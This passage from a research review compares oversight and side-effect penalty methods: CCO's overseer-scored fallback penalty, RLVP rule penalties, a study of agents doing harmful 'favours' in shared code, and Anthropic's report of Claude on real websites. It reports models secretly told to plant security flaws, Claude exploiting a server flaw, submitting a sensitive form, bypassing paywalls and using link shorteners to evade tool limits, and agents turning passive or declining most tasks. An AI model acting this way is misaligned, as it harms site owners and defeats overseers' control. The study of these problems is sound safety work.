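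That understates the drop in success, because 45 of the 115 tasks were ambiguous and count as met whatever the agent does. The whole drop came from the other 70, where GPT-5.4's success rate fell from about 93 to 66 per cent. On the other hand, no simulated user answers the agent's questions. In a real office someone could answer them, so some of those failures would only have been delays.

### Overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities

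AUP penalises changes in attainable utility, which nobody can calculate for a whole office or code repository. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of the penalty but replaces attainable utility with scores from a panel of overseers. An overseer can be anything that produces a number, such as a smaller language model or a simple safety check.

In this method, called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), the agent has several possible actions, including a harmless fallback such as declining the task. CCO selects the action with the highest value of

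usefulness − λ × Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(fallback)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. Gains and losses both count, as in AUP, so CCO also penalises an action that every overseer considers much safer than the fallback.

CCO also adjusts λ as the agent works. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of harm, α. After each action, the program observes a loss, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, and then updates λ:

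new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel the increase from one harmful action, so λ stays level when 1 action in 20 is harmful, which is the target rate.

Adding up the updates gives the average loss over n actions:

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × n)

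The average can stay well above α only if λ keeps growing. But once λ passes a threshold, the agent always chooses the fallback, which causes no loss, so λ falls again.

Suppose the most tempting action is worth 0.6 more than the fallback, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 1.5 in total. The agent chooses the fallback once λ reaches 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. A single update can push λ at most 0.3 past this threshold, so λ never exceeds 0.7. If λ starts at 0, the average loss over 300 actions is at most 0.05 + 0.7 / 90, or about 0.058.

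This guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen. It requires a fallback that is always available and harmless, and feedback on whether each action did harm. The proofs allow for random errors and limited delays in that feedback. At least one overseer must also score every other action differently from the fallback. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the fallback, no value of λ will rule it out. If the scores differ only slightly, λ must be very large, which may rule out useful actions too.

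The guarantee also applies only to the long-run rate of harm. If λ starts at 0, the agent has to do some harm before the penalty has any effect. According to the paper, CCO is less suitable for preventing rare catastrophes.

### The price of a target rate

The researchers tested CCO on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough patch was the fallback. Half the time, the researchers secretly instructed it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, and each copy was given only the problem, the patch and four randomly chosen files.

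| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO stayed close to most of its targets, but gave up much of the possible gain to do so. With a target of 5 per cent, it gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the fallback from the most thorough patch.

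A random choice between those two patches would have done nearly as well as CCO. Taking the thorough patch 1 time in 11 would also have let through a flaw in 5 per cent of cases, and would have solved about 13.5 per cent of the problems. At a flaw rate of 21 per cent, random choice would have solved 18.5 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent for CCO. The designer would have to know how often the agent plants flaws to set the odds, whereas CCO adjusts by itself. Apart from this adjustment, the overseers' judgements seem to have added little in this experiment.

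The ability to adjust helps when conditions change. In another test, the chance of a secret instruction rose from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a target of 5 per cent, CCO let through flaws in 6.1 per cent of cases during the riskier period, compared with 18.2 per cent for a majority vote among the overseers with an acceptance threshold that also adapted.

In a simpler version of the software experiment, the chance of a secret instruction was 30 per cent and the agent could decline to submit a patch. CCO kept flaws down to 6.3 per cent by declining two-thirds of the tasks.

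CCO lowered the agent's score less in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with moral choices. In one game, it reduced the violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without lowering the score. In another, it reduced the violation rate from 30 to 12 per cent but lowered the score by about a fifth. The games have no option to do nothing, so the researchers used the option with the fewest violations as the fallback.

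CCO aims for a fixed rate of harm, so it lowers λ when harm becomes rarer than the target, and its agent takes more risks when the world is safer. A gridworld experiment compared it with ordinary AUP, which keeps λ fixed. The agent crosses a field where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, CCO's harm score was 61, compared with 88 for AUP. In winter, CCO's score was 55 and AUP's was 19. The researchers consider this the right tradeoff because the CCO agent also explored almost twice as many squares in winter.

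### Penalising the path and rewarding the outcome

CCO chooses among an agent's actions without retraining it, whereas *RLVP* describes a way to train agents to avoid certain actions. Its motivating example is an agent that makes phone calls for a customer. The agent might settle a billing dispute sooner by calling outside business hours or skipping an identity check. A reward for settling the dispute cannot discourage these shortcuts and may encourage them.

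RLVP keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a program that checks each action against a set of rules. A forbidden action incurs a penalty, and a required one, such as checking a customer's identity, earns a credit. Training applies each penalty or credit to the words that produced the action. The method does not compare the action with doing nothing or measure how much the action changed.

The rules also help when every attempt fails. The underlying training algorithm runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them fail, they receive the same outcome reward and the agent learns nothing from it. Under RLVP, an attempt that runs the software tests can still score higher than one that tampers with them.

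An agent could avoid most penalties by doing very little, but the paper reports that its agents did not become passive. The best evidence comes from simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, where agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every attempt, while those trained with RLVP broke almost no rules. The RLVP agents still completed most of their tasks and took about as many actions as before.

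The evidence from TerminalBench, where agents run real commands in isolated computer environments, is weaker:

| | Outcome reward only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The RLVP agent was clearly not idle, but its extra productive actions did not lead to more completed tasks. The difference in completed tasks between the two agents is well within the variation between runs. Both agents failed so often that the experiment cannot show whether the penalty would hold back a capable agent.

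A software-repair experiment shows why activity is a poor measure of usefulness. RLVP raised productive actions from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but the agent still fixed essentially no bugs. According to the paper, part of this increase was to be expected because the agent earned credit for editing code and running tests. Penalised behaviour also fell, which is better evidence that the agent had learned some discipline.

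Agents became passive when the rules did not fit the task. In an airline customer-service test, general rules about checking before acting led the agent to avoid the actions they covered. Rules based on the airline's own policies prevented this, but the agent's reward reached only 0.35 by the end of training, compared with 0.50 for an agent trained on outcomes alone. Rules cannot specify which of the allowed booking changes a particular customer wants.

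People had to write the rules by hand. In a small customer-service experiment, the researchers tried replacing these rules with the model's own judgement of its actions. The model caught every violation but also raised some false alarms. Agents trained on its verdicts averaged 0.94 violations per attempt and completed no tasks, while those trained on fixed rules averaged 0.38 violations and completed a third of their tasks. That completion rate varied so much between the three runs that one successful run could account for it.

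CCO also relies on fallible judges, but its agent does not train on their scores, so it has less opportunity to learn what they miss. RLVP penalizes actions, which avoids the mistake in Google's training run, which penalized the model's written reasoning.

### Favours between agents

An agent can also cause side effects by helping another agent. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied pairs of agents with separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent can edit only its own files and must ask an administrator for any other change. The administrator approves only harmless changes, but stops responding after two warm-up tasks.

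One agent then needs a change to a file that the other owns. The owner can make the change without review, but nobody has told it to help and it gains nothing by helping. Choudhury and colleagues call making such a change a favour. Across four models, at least one favour occurred in 58.8 per cent of the series of ten tasks that followed the warm-up.

Half of these tasks were traps, in which the obvious change would break software belonging to a team that had no agent present, but a careful alternative was always available. For instance, if one service needs pages of 1,000 items, the owner can raise the shared limit from 100, which affects every service, or create a separate limit for that one. Across all models, 43.7 per cent of favours on trap tasks did damage. The rate ranged from close to zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 75 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

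The researchers then tried a penalty on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, without retraining it, in a series of only traps. They told both agents that each would lose 10 points for every test that failed in an absent team's software, and showed them a running record of their losses. In two further versions, the agents lost no points but received reports of the failures after each task. The reports in one version identified the files responsible, and those in the other also identified the exact edit.

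Multiplying the share of tasks with a favour by the share of favours that did damage gives the last two columns of this table:

| | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did damage | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks with a harmless favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Report naming the files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21.0% | 61.5% |
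| Report naming the edit | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18.0% | 69.0% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and about four-fifths of that reduction came from safer edits rather than fewer favours. Harmless favours became more common. The penalty also lowered the success rate of the agents that needed help, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

Some of the help lost under the penalty would have been harmless. In one task, when there was no penalty, the owner extended how long a single service kept its logs and did not change the setting for any other service. With the penalty, it endorsed the same proposal but left the edit to the administrator, who never replied.

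The most detailed reports prevented almost as much damage as the penalty, and the agents granted more favours than before. This suggests that the agents had often done damage because they did not know what their edits would break.

Stricter rules were less useful. When the researchers told agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed, favours stopped, but no agent that needed help completed its task. When they told agents to send requests only to the administrator, owners still granted favours on 61 per cent of tasks, because the owners could see the requests in a shared channel.

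Restoring the administrator worked best. In a smaller test, when the administrator kept responding, favours disappeared and the agents that needed changes succeeded on 93 per cent of tasks, compared with 54 per cent when the administrator stopped responding.

### Baselines, rules and lost work

CCO is the closest of these methods to an impact penalty with an inaction baseline, although in both main experiments its fallback was an action. The other methods rely on a person to specify what is forbidden or what counts as damage:

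| Method | Point of comparison | What people must supply | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before certain changes | None | A general instruction | 21 to 27 points of success on clear tasks |
| CCO | A harmless fallback | The fallback and a way to detect harm | 14.3% of problems solved instead of 29.0%, at a 5% target |
| RLVP | None | A rule for each kind of bad action | Little in simulated tasks, but a reward of 0.35 instead of 0.50 in airline service |
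| Penalty for harmful favours | Other teams' software working as before | Tests of that software | 7 points of success for the agents needing help |
| Own-task rule | None | The limits of each task | All success for the agents needing help |

The costs are not directly comparable, because the tasks and models differ.

### Restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real computer systems, including some US government websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world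 impact.

Each method would probably have caught some of these actions and missed others. SABench's program would count the form as an unauthorised change, but not the taking of data from behind a paywall, because it ignores actions that only read information. A rule against link shorteners would work once someone had thought to write it. CCO's overseers might find a shortened link suspicious without such a rule, but λ would rise only if the program received information that harm had occurred.

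AUP might count Claude's access to the server as an increase in what Claude could achieve. But submitting a form could waste the time of the people who handle it while barely changing Claude's own abilities.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents a model under evaluation from submitting a real form by mistake, but Anthropic also learns less about how the model would behave on the real web.
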